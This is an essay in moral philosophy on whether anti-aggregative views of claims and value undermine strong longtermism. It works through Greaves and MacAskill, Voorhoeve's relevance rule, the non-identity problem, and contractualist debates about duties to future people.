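# Anti-aggregationist ethics and the astronomical stakes of the long-term future

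## The argument from vast numbers and the views that refuse to add

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Most appeals on behalf of future generations concern the next few decades, or perhaps the next century, but longtermists look much further ahead. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe the idea that what we should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. According to strong longtermism, those effects are the most important feature of our most important decisions. Longtermists give high priority to preventing human extinction, because extinction would rule out all later lives.

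The usual argument for longtermism depends on adding up benefits across people. Any one future person gains very little from what we do today, but there may be so many future people that the total gain is enormous. On anti-aggregative moral views, many small or improbable benefits do not always add up to outweigh a few large ones. Someone who holds such a view can agree that future people matter as much as we do and still reject the longtermist's conclusion.

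### The longtermist sum

Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, circulated in 2019 and rewritten in 2021, contains the version of the argument that critics usually answer. The argument starts from an empirical premise about the size of the future and a moral premise about whose good counts.

The 2019 version uses an expected figure of at least one quadrillion (10¹⁵) future people. An expected figure is weighted by probability, so a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 people counts as ten people. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1 per cent chance that civilisation lasts until Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, with ten billion people per century. A billion years is ten million centuries, which makes 10¹⁷ people, and 1 per cent of that is 10¹⁵. The rewritten paper, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), gives three estimates. The most cautious, 100 trillion (10¹⁴),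 assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, again with ten billion people per century. They base the million years on how long other mammal species last. This estimate leaves out any chance of space settlement or conscious digital beings. Their main estimate, which includes such chances, is 10²⁴.

A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people would only halve these figures, while a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for a hundred million years would multiply the cautious figure by about a hundred. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson cites Thorstad's arguments that Earth's long habitable period does not show that the expected population is very large, and a reply by Chappell that Wilkinson finds persuasive. Anti-aggregationists need not take a side, because their objection to adding applies even if the numbers are right.

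The moral premise is that all the consequences of an action matter equally, whenever they occur, after allowing for how predictable they are. This rules out discounting people's well-being merely because they live later. The argument depends on this premise, because if we discounted well-being by 1 per cent a year, the next hundred years would outweigh all the years after them, even if the future were endless.

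Greaves and MacAskill combine the premises in a short formula for comparing two actions. Let ΔS be the average yearly difference in expected value between the actions over the near future, which lasts t years, and let ΔL be the average yearly difference from then until some final date T. The overall difference is t·ΔS + (T − t)·ΔL. If the near future is the next 100 years, and a 1 per cent chance of a billion years counts as ten million years, the far future is 100,000 times as long as the near future. An action can therefore match its rival by doing one hundred-thousandth as much good per year in the far future as the rival does per year in the near future.

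Most effects fade over time, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that this is true of some decisions. Their clearest exception is extinction. Humanity, once gone, has almost no chance of evolving again, and if it survives the present dangers it may last a very long time, so even a slight change in the odds now has lasting effects. On the cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, is equivalent in expected value to saving a million lives (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶). On the 2019 figure of a quadrillion, it is equivalent to saving ten million.

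This calculation equates value with total welfare and assumes that future lives are good on average, though Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case also holds under several other assumptions. It leaves open whether we must do what has the most expected value. The anti-aggregationist cares about how the million arises. No one person receives a million lives' worth of benefit; the action changes the odds by 1 in 100 million, and we get a million only by multiplying that change by 100 trillion lives.

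### Claims, and three ways of weighing them

Philosophers who object to this kind of total usually begin with the idea of a claim. A person has a claim in a choice if one option would leave them better off than another would. (Some writers call this a "complaint", from the perspective of the person who loses out.) A claim is stronger the more its holder stands to gain, so a claim to escape death is far stronger than a claim to escape a headache. Many also think a claim is stronger the worse off its holder would otherwise be. Claims compete when we cannot satisfy them all.

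Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses a case called Late Train. An unconscious man lies on the track ahead of a large driverless train. The train will kill him unless a bystander pulls a lever to brake it, which will make all its passengers somewhat late. We are to ignore any deaths the delays might cause, so each passenger stands to lose only a little time.

Suppose the man would lose a million units of well-being by dying and each passenger would lose one unit by being late. Someone who adds up claims will stop the train if it carries fewer than a million people and let the man die if it carries more. Curran finds it clear that the bystander must pull the lever however many passengers there are. But Curran accepts adding in some cases. If we can save either one person from death or ten people from quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), it seems right to weigh the ten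 claims together against the one.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, points out that a single question separates the main positions. If you can save either one person from a very serious harm or some number of people from a lesser harm, is there any number large enough that you should save the larger group?

On a fully aggregative view, we sum the claims on each side, so enough lesser harms will always outweigh a greater one, however slight each of them is. That means letting the man on the track die if the train carries enough passengers.

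On a non-aggregative view, we never add claims together. We compare them one against one and satisfy the strongest. This means the bystander should stop the train, but also that we must save one person from death even if that leaves ten people, or ten thousand, quadriplegic.

On a partially aggregative view, the numbers matter only when the two harms are close enough in seriousness. Quadriplegia is close enough to death, but a late arrival is not, so we stop the train and also save the ten. Heikkinen's term "anti-aggregative" covers both non-aggregative and partially aggregative views.

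Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey that asked 532 people whether preventing many cases of paraplegia, or many mild headaches, could take priority over preventing one death. About 64 per cent thought that enough cases of paraplegia could but that no number of headaches could. Another 31 per cent thought that neither could, and only 4 per cent gave the fully aggregative answer that both could. The respondents were mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that they probably do not represent even philosophers in general. The survey still shows that the mixed view appeals to more people than the few who have defended it in print.

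There are two common motives for resisting aggregation. One is the separateness of persons. If a million passengers each lose a few minutes, nobody loses a million times that, and Curran argues that speaking of one huge complaint on their behalf invents a being who suffers the sum. The other is respect for the person with most at stake. Weighing a man's life against other people's punctuality seems to fail to take seriously what he stands to lose. Taken alone, the separateness of persons also counts against the adding that partial aggregationists accept, because nobody suffers ten quadriplegias either. Voorhoeve therefore treats the partial view as a compromise between two ways of respecting people's equal worth: giving equal weight to every claim of the same strength, which favours adding, and considering each person's claim separately, which does not.

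### Voorhoeve's rule

The most influential version of the partial view is the principle that Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, named "Aggregate Relevant Claims". For a choice between two groups, where everyone within a group has the same claim, it amounts to a short procedure:

1. Find the strongest claim on either side.
2. Drop every competing claim that is not relevant to it, meaning every claim that is not strong enough in comparison.
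3. Add up the claims that remain, each weighted by its strength, and choose the side with the larger sum.

Suppose a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against quadriplegia 70 and a claim against being late 0.0001. Suppose also that a claim is relevant only if it has at least half the strength of the strongest one. The ten quadriplegia claims pass this test and sum to 700, against 100 for the single death, so we save the ten. A billion train passengers' claims would sum to 100,000, but each one fails the test, so we don't add them and we save the man. In Voorhoeve's account, the threshold depends on whether the person with the weaker claim could permissibly put it ahead of the stronger one, and Voorhoeve gives no number like my "half".

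The order of the steps matters because, as Mann (2022) explains in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, a life disables the headaches on the other side rather than outweighing them. An outweighed reason still has weight, so more reasons of the same kind could reverse the result, but a disabled reason has no weight in that choice. The same headache might count again if the alternative were to save somebody's finger.

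The procedure runs into trouble when there are more than two options. Mann considers a choice between saving one person from death, 100 people from serious injury, or a million people from headaches. Suppose that serious injury is relevant to death, that headaches are relevant to serious injury but not to death, and that 100 injuries outweigh a death and 1,000 headaches outweigh an injury. Taken in pairs, the injuries beat the death, the headaches beat the injuries, and the death beats the headaches, so every option loses to another. Voorhoeve avoids this cycle by measuring relevance against the strongest competing claim among all the options, which excludes the headaches and leaves the injuries as the winner. Mann accepts that verdict but argues that the method goes wrong in other cases.

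Mixed groups raise a different problem, which *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) calls the anchoring problem. Suppose we should save ten people from severe impairment rather than one person from death. Now add ten people facing mild impairment to each group. If we measure each claim against the strongest claim it competes with, the mild claims in the dying person's group count, because they compete with nothing worse than severe impairment, but those in the other group don't, because they compete with a death. Adding the same claims to both groups therefore strengthens only the dying person's group. These problems are serious for anyone who wants a complete theory of whom to help, but they cast less doubt on the verdicts about Late Train and the ten quadriplegics, where there are two options and everyone in a group stands to lose the same thing.

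### Claims under risk

In the cases so far, everyone has known who will lose what. That is never true of attempts to improve the far future. There are two ways to work out people's claims when an outcome is uncertain.

Judging ex ante, we identify people independently of what happens, by name for instance, and ask what each option does to that particular person's prospects. Judging ex post, we identify people by what happens to them, as "the person who will die without treatment", whoever that is. If the harm may not happen at all, we reduce the strength of an ex post claim according to how little the act changes its probability. (Greaves and MacAskill also call their thesis an ex ante one, but they mean only that we should judge options on the information available when we choose.)

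Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* illustrates the difference with a case called Side Effects. We know that exactly one of a million people will die of a disease without treatment, but we cannot find out which one. Each person's risk is therefore one in a million, or 0.0001 per cent (Curran's draft mistakenly says 0.001 per cent). A pill would remove the risk but make everyone who takes it feel sick. For each person, the nausea is worse than the tiny risk, though dying would be far worse than nausea.

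If death is a harm of 1,000,000 units and nausea a harm of 2, then removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth 1 unit to each person, and the pill leaves everyone 1 unit worse off in expectation. Ex ante, a million people have a claim against the pill and nobody has a claim in its favour, so we should withhold it. Ex post, somebody will certainly die without it. That person's claim is not discounted, and the competing claims are a million claims to avoid nausea, each trivial by comparison. A non-aggregationist who judges ex post must therefore hand out the pill, and so must a partial aggregationist who thinks nausea irrelevant to death. Curran thinks each perspective captures something important, because the pill is in no one's interest ex ante but somebody's life depends on it ex post.

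A full aggregationist does not have to choose between the two perspectives in this case, because both give the same total. The nausea adds up to two million units and the death to one million, and the difference equals the sum of the million expected losses of 1 unit each. That total counts against the pill.

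## From what is best to what we ought to do

The number of lives an action saves in expectation, even if it is a million, measures how much good the action does but does not settle whether anyone has a duty to perform it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore defend two theses, one about value and one about duty. Axiological strong longtermism is the claim that, in the most important decisions we face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Deontic strong longtermism is the claim that we ought to choose such an option in those decisions. Either could be true without the other. As Heikkinen points out, we might have no duty to do what is best, or we might have a duty to preserve humanity's cultural achievements even if the axiological thesis were false.

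Longtermists first add up small or improbable benefits across trillions of people to show that one option is better. They then let that total decide what we ought to do, even when someone who would benefit from the other option has a much stronger claim than any of those people. Someone can accept the first step and reject the second, for example by holding that enough headaches are worse than a death but that we must still prevent the death rather than the headaches.

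### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill connect the two theses with an argument that has two premises:

1. When an option's stakes are enormous in terms of value, no serious side-constraint applies and any personal prerogatives are fairly weak, we ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions we face today meet all three conditions.

A side-constraint is a prohibition, such as the one on torture, that applies even when breaking it would do more good. A prerogative permits people to put their own interests, or their family, ahead of the general good. If both premises are true, we ought to choose a near-best option in these decisions. The axiological thesis implies that those options are near-best for the far future, so the deontic thesis follows.

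Greaves and MacAskill support the first premise with cases where rigid rules look wrong. Kant held that we may not lie even to save a friend's life, and most people disagree. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries, life with their families and even their safety. The premise is also compatible with some rigid rules, such as, perhaps, that we may always save our own child, whatever others lose as a result.

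The second premise is easiest to accept for a donor who has already set aside a sum for charity. Giving it to one cause rather than another breaks no prohibition and need not require much sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill think the premise is less clear when applied to how much a person or a society should give in total. But they argue that even if morality can demand only so much, rich societies are nowhere near that limit.

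The 2019 version of the paper made a stronger claim. In Heikkinen's summary, it applied to "a wide class of decision situations", and constraints and prerogatives lost their force once the stakes were high enough. The 2021 version applies only to the most important decisions, and only where there is no serious constraint. Greaves and MacAskill add that they do not think strong longtermism would justify atrocities such as the Reign of Terror, even if the French Revolution had good long-term effects. Greaves and colleagues include the paper in *Essays on Longtermism*, which also contains a chapter by Charlotte Unruh disputing the first premise. Richard Yetter Chappell replies to Unruh in *In defense of stakes sensitivity* and quotes the premise in its 2021 wording.

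Wilkinson thinks these restrictions prevent any conflict with common non-consequentialist principles. That seems right about constraints and prerogatives, but an anti-aggregationist's objection concerns neither. A donor who helps a million people slightly and lets one person die kills nobody and makes no special sacrifice. This case can meet all the conditions in the first premise, and the anti-aggregationist will still say that the donor should have saved the one person.

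### Large stakes made of small claims

In *Staking Our Future* (2019), Mogensen argued that there are strong grounds for rejecting the first premise, which Heikkinen, following Mogensen, calls the Stakes Principle. Heikkinen's own diagnosis starts from the examples that make the principle attractive. We should lie to a murderer if that will save ten people, and perhaps we should kill one person if that will save thousands. Each of the ten has a far stronger claim than the murderer, while in the second example everyone's claim is equally strong. High stakes seem to override a rule in both cases, but each person who benefits also has a claim at least as strong as that of anyone who loses out.

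Heikkinen then imagines that we could prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe by leaving one person to die. Suppose that a death removes a million units of well-being and a broken nail removes a thousandth of a unit. A trillion broken nails then remove a billion units, as much as a thousand deaths. If only the total matters, preventing those broken nails is as important as saving a thousand lives. Most people who would tell a lie to save a thousand lives would not let somebody die to prevent the broken nails, so their judgement about the lie is poor evidence that only the total matters.

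Chappell's examples have the same limitation. In one, we can press a button that sends a robot to rescue a drowning stranger, or another that supports the arts. Chappell allows that some people may think it permissible to choose the arts, but argues that this would clearly be indecent if the first button averted a genocide. This is persuasive, but each victim of a genocide stands to lose their life. The example supports a narrower principle, that high stakes override other considerations when the individual claims behind them are strong enough.

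Longtermists could adopt the narrower principle. They would then have a duty to put the far future first only when future people's claims were close in strength to the strongest claims of people alive now. Heikkinen advises against this because few of the projects longtermists favour would meet this condition. Most offer each future person either a fairly small benefit or a tiny chance of a large one. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to argue that anti-aggregative views are false.

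### Voting and fighting

Greaves and MacAskill offer a short argument of that kind. They consider a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, and people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce their carbon footprint. In each case, the expected benefit to any one other person is tiny. Yet in at least some of these cases the person clearly has a duty to act, and Greaves and MacAskill think the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall. If tiny benefits never counted, there would be no such duty.

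Heikkinen replies that partially aggregative views do not always dismiss small benefits, because whether a small claim counts depends on what it competes with. If voting meant leaving somebody to die, you should save them instead. On an ordinary polling day, no such claim competes with voting. Heikkinen concedes that the argument may work against strictly non-aggregative views.

This reply leaves out the burden on the voter. Suppose that one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and that the better result is worth £100 to each of 60 million citizens. The expected total is £600, more than enough to justify an hour in a queue. But each citizen's share is a thousandth of a penny, which is trivial compared with the voter's hour. A partial aggregationist who measures claims in this way will exclude all 60 million shares, as in Late Train, the case of the man on the track.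 The soldier is even harder to account for, because his or her life is at risk and each compatriot gains very little from one more recruit.

Anti-aggregationists therefore need another explanation of these duties. Heikkinen suggests, without endorsing the idea, that voting may simply be part of being a citizen, however little good it does. Heikkinen also argues that full aggregationists face a separate puzzle raised by these examples, about harms that many people cause together although no single act seems to make a difference. Full aggregationists do face this puzzle if a single act really makes no difference. But if the act has a small chance of making a large difference, as in the election above, only full aggregationists have a simple answer.

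Even so, the examples don't show that we may let somebody die for the sake of a large total. The voter and the soldier make the sacrifice themselves. A donor who chooses the far future over a sick child leaves the child to bear the loss, and we can have a duty to make a sacrifice that we would have no right to impose on someone else. In a footnote crediting a referee, Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge a related difference: none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, which may make them unlike a choice between the near and the far future.

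### Whether the better option is permissible

Even if the deontic thesis is false, longtermists can still say that the far future is where we can do the most good, which is what many donors want to know. Heikkinen reports that Greaves and MacAskill made this point in 2019 and added that the most plausible anti-aggregative views are about duty and so do not threaten the axiological thesis.

This works if the duty to help others leaves us free to choose whom we help. Unruh, for example, holds that we must help others often enough but need not do whatever is best for them. On this view, a donor may give everything to help the far future, but may also give to the local hospice instead.

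Anti-aggregative views can be stricter. Suppose the train in Late Train carries two million passengers, twice the number whose delays would add up to the man's death. If value is a simple total, the outcome is better if the train runs on. On an anti-aggregative view of duty, the bystander must stop it anyway, so choosing the better outcome is impermissible. Heikkinen similarly concludes that where a present person's claim takes priority, the longtermist option could be impermissible, and the axiological thesis would not guide our choice even if it were true.

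How often this happens depends on what we owe to strangers. The bystander can save the man without giving anything up, whereas a donor gives up money and may have a right to keep it. But a right to keep the money doesn't imply a right to give it to whichever group one likes. Once the donor has decided to give, helping one group costs no more than helping another, and an anti-aggregationist can insist that the donor help those with the strongest claim first. An anti-aggregationist who agrees with Unruh about charity would not insist on this, and could accept the longtermist's fallback.

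Chappell raises a deeper difficulty in the discussion below the essay. If we ought to do something, it seems odd that we should also hope to fail. Yet if two million punctual arrivals are preferable to one man's life, the bystander ought to pull the lever to save the man and hope that it jams. One reply is that the bystander should hope the man survives, because we should not prefer the outcome with the larger total. That is reasonable in Late Train, but it gives up the idea that anti-aggregation is only about duty.

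### When value itself does not add up

On an anti-aggregative view of value, no number of late arrivals is as bad as one death. Greaves and MacAskill consider such views less plausible than anti-aggregative views of duty, and Heikkinen is inclined to agree. But anti-aggregative views of value threaten the argument for longtermism at an earlier step, because someone who holds one need not accept that a vast number of small benefits makes the far-future option better.

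Wilkinson argues that longtermism, as a claim about value, is hard to reject. One principle in the argument is that an outcome is better if it has more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality. Suppose that ten people alive now could have lives worth 100 each, followed by 1,000 future people with lives worth 50. Alternatively, the ten could have lives worth 50, followed by 2,000 different future people with lives worth 100. The second outcome has a higher total (200,500 against 51,000), a higher average (about 99.8 against 50.5) and less inequality, so anyone who denies that it is better must give up the principle. The principle doesn't apply to Late Train, because letting the train run on produces a higher total and average but also more inequality, since one man loses everything. Someone can therefore accept the principle and still deny that enough late arrivals outweigh a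 death.

Extinction also changes how many people there will be, and some theories seem to avoid summing value as longtermists do without appealing to individuals' claims. A theory of value is additive if the value of a world is the sum of each individual's contribution, which depends only on how well that individual's life goes. Total utilitarianism is additive, but average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average well-being, is not. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved that many non-additive theories behave like additive ones when there is a large enough "background population", meaning individuals whose number and well-being our choices don't affect.

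For example, suppose ten people have lives worth 1 each. We can either raise them all to 2 or leave them as they are and create 100 more people with lives worth 1.5. The first option gives an average of 2 and the second an average of about 1.45, so an average utilitarian prefers the first. If there are also 10,000 background individuals with lives worth 0, the averages become 20/10,010, or about 0.002, and 160/10,110, or about 0.016, so the average utilitarian prefers to create the 100 people. Five background individuals would be enough to reverse the ranking.

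If we add n people with average well-being w to a background population of N people with average well-being c, the overall average changes by n(w − c)/(n + N). When N is enormous, the denominator is almost the same whatever we do, so the ranking of our options by average well-being depends on n(w − c). This is the sum of the amounts by which each new person's well-being exceeds the background average. Critical-level utilitarianism is the theory that adds up lives in this way.

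Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is very large. They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with about 10¹⁷ future people if humanity keeps its present numbers until Earth becomes uninhabitable. They calculate how much well-being the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent those future lives. They assume ten billion present people with lives worth 1, future people with lives worth 2, a background average of 0 and a 50 per cent risk. The last column below applies their exchange rates to a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk.

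| Theory | Background population | Loss of well-being worth accepting, per present person |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | None | 0.0000002% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Any size | 2% |

The figure of 10¹³ counts only past mammals and gives them less weight for their smaller brains and shorter lives. The figure of 10²⁰ is roughly a lower bound for all past vertebrates. Even the smaller figure makes preventing catastrophe 2,000 times as important to an average utilitarian as it would be with no background population.

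An average utilitarian might reply that we should ignore everyone we cannot affect, including past animals. Tarsney and Thomas answer that doing so would abandon the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that many wild animals in the coming century would still count as background. Their result also depends on future lives being better than the background average. If those lives were worse, the same mathematics would make humanity's survival enormously bad by the average utilitarian's standard.

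The result covers average utilitarianism, several theories that give weight to equality, and theories on which each extra life adds less value than the one before. One theory that resists adding but is not covered is geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, which ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each a fixed fraction of the weight of the person before. With a large background population, this theory gives the worse off absolute priority. If enough background individuals have lives worth 100, the theory implies that it is better to add two people at 99 than one at 98 and one at 1,000. A loss of one unit to the first person outweighs a gain of 901 to the second, and it would outweigh any larger gain if the background population were large enough. Tarsney and Thomas regard such verdicts as a reason to doubt the theory, although the verdicts resemble those of anti-aggregationists.

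Lexical theories, on which no amount of a lesser good can equal a greater one, are not additive in Tarsney and Thomas's sense, and their main theorems do not show that these theories become additive. Tarsney and Thomas note that such theories may complicate the argument from the size of the future without necessarily blocking it. They also leave open what happens to theories that rank options in a cycle, as a partially aggregative view does when applied to pairs of options. The same is true of person-affecting theories, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Tarsney and Thomas describe outcomes only by how many individuals there are at each level of well-being. A view based on claims also requires information about who those individuals are, because a claim depends on how much better off one option would make a particular person.

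## Whether future and merely possible people have claims on us

A claim must belong to someone, and our choices help determine who will be alive to have one. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, compares three women whose choices differ in how they affect who will live.

Ruth is pregnant, and her child has a disease that will be fatal at forty. If Ruth takes a painless treatment, the same child will live to eighty.

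Clare has not conceived yet. If she conceives now, her child will have the disease and die at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty.

Any child Sarah had would have the disease and die at forty. The child's life would probably be well worth living until then, because the disease has no earlier effects. Sarah must choose between having such a child and having none.

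Ruth's child will exist whatever she does. Clare will have one child either way, but her choice determines which child. Sarah's choice determines whether there is a child at all. A theory built on claims must specify which of these children have standing, meaning that we owe it to them to consider their interests.

Hardly anyone in the far future is in the position of Ruth's child. As Parfit points out, most of us would never have existed if our parents' lives had gone even slightly differently before we were conceived. A large policy changes the details of many lives, and those changes spread until the population is entirely different from the one that another policy would have produced. Efforts to improve the far future therefore mostly concern people like Clare's child, who will live instead of somebody else, while efforts to prevent extinction mostly concern people like Sarah's child,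 who will have nobody in their place if they never live.

### Objections on one's own behalf

The best-known moral theory built on claims is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Scanlon allows people to reject a principle only for personal reasons, meaning reasons they have on their own behalf. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, illustrates this with Scanlon's example of a plan to build a theme park in the Grand Canyon. A visitor could object that they would lose the chance to enjoy the landscape, but not that the canyon is valuable in itself. Nor could anyone object merely that a principle would lower the total well-being in the world. As Curran explains, contractualists also compare objections one at a time, so the standard form of their theory is non-aggregative.

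Ruth's child clearly has standing. Scanlon holds that we can wrong anyone who has lived, is alive or will actually live, so it doesn't matter that the child is not born yet. If Ruth refuses the treatment, her child loses forty years of life and can object to any principle that allows the refusal.

The restriction to personal reasons seems to exclude the child Sarah might have. If Sarah decides not to have a child, no one will ever exist who could object on their own behalf. Somebody else could say the world would have been better with another happy person in it, but that is an impersonal reason. A merely possible person therefore seems to have no claim to exist, however good their life would have been.

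### Why Clare's child has no obvious complaint

Most people think Clare ought to wait, but this is hard to explain in terms of claims. Suppose the child she would conceive now is Adam and the child she would conceive later is Beth. If she conceives now, Adam lives for forty years. He cannot complain that he lost another forty, because if Clare had waited, he would not have existed. Beth cannot complain either, because she never exists. Clare's choice gives nobody a worse life than they would otherwise have had, so it seems to wrong nobody.

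This is the non-identity problem, and Parfit shows that it also arises for whole societies. Suppose we choose a cheap energy policy that increases global warming, and centuries later the resulting floods and droughts kill many people and make life much worse for others. If we had chosen the expensive policy, different people would have lived in those centuries. Those who suffer under the cheap policy would never have existed without it, so if their lives are still worth living, it has not made them worse off. Parfit believes the policy is just as wrong as if it had made them worse off. Others think we have some reason to avoid such effects, but a weaker one.

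One response is that we can wrong people without making them worse off than they would have been, for example by violating their rights. In *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, Hurley and Weinberg argue that theories concerned only with producing the best outcome cannot explain how the victims in these cases are wronged, whereas theories that recognise what we owe to each person can. Parfit replies by comparing Clare with Sarah, who gives her child the same forty years that Clare gives Adam. Most people think that Sarah does nothing wrong. So if Clare acts wrongly, it must be because she could have had Beth instead, and not because of how she treats Adam.

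That seems right about Clare. It is less decisive for people who die in floods we caused, since it may be wrong to cause someone's death even if the same policy led to their birth. But such a right would give longtermists only part of what they want. It would protect future people from certain harms but would not give us a duty to replace good lives with better ones.

### Roles and types of person

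Scanlon has suggested another answer in a passage that Martin quotes, where he writes that the relevant objections are those "any individual would have in virtue of being in a certain position". People living with severe pollution might then have an objection simply because of their position, even if they would not have existed under a cleaner policy. Scanlon adds that he has no worked-out view, but several philosophers have tried to provide one.

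Caspar Hare appeals to roles. The phrase "Clare's child" can mean a particular person, such as Adam, or whoever turns out to be Clare's child. In the second sense, Clare's child will live longer if Clare waits. Hare argues that we can have obligations to people described in this way. But things can go better for whoever fills a role without going better for anyone. If a club replaces its treasurer with a richer one, the club has a richer treasurer, but nobody has become richer. Martin notes that Hare does not assume that a parent who fails in such an obligation wrongs the particular child. Hare's proposal may therefore explain why Clare should wait, but it does not give Adam a claim.

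Rahul Kumar thinks Adam does have one. On his account, moral principles specify what people of one type owe to people of another, much as laws do. We can work out what employers owe to employees without knowing who the employees will be, and an employer who violates the resulting principle wrongs the actual employee. In the same way, we can work out what the present generation owes to people who will live later. If we fail to give them what we owe, we wrong whoever turns out to be alive.

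Kumar argues in *Risking Future Generations* (2018) that you can wrong people without leaving them worse off. If a reckless driver narrowly misses you and your child, nobody is hurt, but you can still complain about the danger. Similarly, Kumar argues, a policy that endangers future people wrongs them even if the danger never materialises.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has developed a similar position at greater length. The doctoral thesis *What we owe to future people* (Finneron-Burns 2015) argues that contractualists can include future people and that their theory avoids the non-identity problem. A later book with the same title (Finneron-Burns 2024) extends contractualism to four questions: how good a life we must leave to future people, when individuals may have children, whether we should ensure that many people live in the future or may allow humanity to die out, and how uncertainty about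 our effects changes what we owe. Martin counts the book among the works that support Kumar's approach.

Corey Katz points out that defenders of this approach make two separate claims. The first is that it avoids the non-identity problem, because principles concern types of people rather than particular people. The second is that it solves the problem, because anyone who breaks a principle wrongs the particular person affected. Martin criticizes the step from the type to the particular person.

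Martin imagines that you must choose between two treatment programmes for a painful disease. Treatment A works better than treatment B but costs more, and no patient can benefit from both because of their medical characteristics. If we think of someone only as "a future patient", they seem to have an objection to B, since patients do better under A. But anyone who could be treated only with B has a strong interest in your choosing it, because they would get nothing under A. The general description leaves out this fact, which matters most to them. Similarly, describing Adam as "a future child" leaves out the fact that he would not exist if Clare waited.

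A defender of types can reply that we often have to reason about general descriptions because we don't know who will be affected. Martin accepts this for the treatment programmes, because a patient faces a real risk of getting the worse treatment if you can't tell which one would suit them. But each possible person in the far future would exist under at most one of two energy policies, so none of them faces a similar risk. The same difference weakens Kumar's analogy, because the child whom the driver endangers already existed and would have been safer if the driver had slowed down.

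Martin's objection is serious, because a theory of what we owe to particular people must account for the facts about them. But the objection does not show that Clare is permitted to conceive now. Martin suggests that contractualists may have to accept that worsening future living conditions is wrong even though it wrongs no one in particular. Such a wrong gives no one a claim, so a theory that only compares claims cannot weigh it against the claim of a child who is sick today.

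### Mogensen on duties to the far future

Longtermists can still say that Clare should wait because that would be better. Mogensen agrees that it would be better but argues that she may have no duty to wait. His argument responds to Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper, which focused on raising the average well-being of future people rather than their number. Anything that raises average well-being over thousands of years also changes who those people are, so it resembles Clare's choice on a vast scale.

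In Mogensen's example, Hiroko will have a blind child if she conceives now and a different, sighted child if she waits a year. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers well-being. It would be permissible for Hiroko to have the blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and to have no child if her only alternative were to have the sighted one. Mogensen thinks it would then be surprising if it were not permissible for her to have the blind child instead of the sighted one.

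This is not a proof, because permissions don't always combine in this way. For example, you may miss lunch with a friend to attempt a dangerous rescue, and you may play video games instead of attempting the rescue, but you may not miss the lunch to play video games. Mogensen argues that anyone who thinks Hiroko must wait has to explain why. Saying that waiting is better is not enough, since having a happy child is plausibly better than having none, yet nobody is required to have one.

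Parfit offers the possible explanation that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some alternative would be worse for nobody, violate nobody's rights and have no other moral flaw. This principle gives the intuitive answer about Clare, but it may also imply that a woman who would be equally content with or without children must have a happy child, if an extra happy life makes the world much better. The principle does not apply when helping the far future means neglecting someone alive now, because that is worse for the person we neglect, so even if Parfit is right about Clare, we may have no duty to put the far future first.

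Longtermists will say that much more is at stake in the far future than one child's sight. Mogensen replies that if Hiroko may decline to wait once, she may presumably do so every time she faces the same choice. If each decision forgoes 10 units of well-being, a billion of them forgo 10 billion, and the total can be as large as we like. This step is open to doubt, because being permitted to do each act in a series does not always mean being permitted to do them all. For example, you may decline to give to charity today without being free to decline every day of your life.

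Mogensen uses Joshua Gert's distinction between justifying and requiring to explain how so much value could fail to create a duty. A reason justifies an act if it makes the act permissible when it would otherwise be wrong, and requires the act if it makes doing anything else wrong. The chance to save a life justifies missing lunch, but does not require you to risk your own life. On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the goodness of a future person's life justifies creating that person but never requires it. An extended version adds that we can have a duty not to create people whose lives would be full of suffering. On this view, we may work and make sacrifices for a better far future, but its value alone does not oblige us to.

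The view is easiest to accept when everyone would be well off anyway. Many people think Hiroko should wait to avoid having a blind child, but few think a woman must wait so that her child will have better senses than normal. Mogensen expects most improvements to the far future to be like the second case, replacing people who would have good lives with people who would have even better ones. The view is much harder to accept in a case Parfit discusses, where a slightly higher standard of living for us causes a toxic waste leak that kills tens of thousands of people five hundred years later. Someone who holds the Non-Requiring View would need to appeal to something else, such as a right not to be killed, to explain why this is wrong.

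### Claims to be created

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, gives future people standing but denies that anyone has a claim to be created, and so argues that contractualists cannot object to extinction on the ground that it would prevent millions of births. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, set out this reasoning and criticise it. On that reasoning, to wrong people is to fail to take their interests into account, and a principle that lets us not create someone places no burden on that person, who will never exist. A being must exist to have interests, but existence is not itself one of them. Finneron-Burns also warns that if possible people could object to not being created, almost everything we do might be wrong, because almost everything we do prevents somebody from existing.

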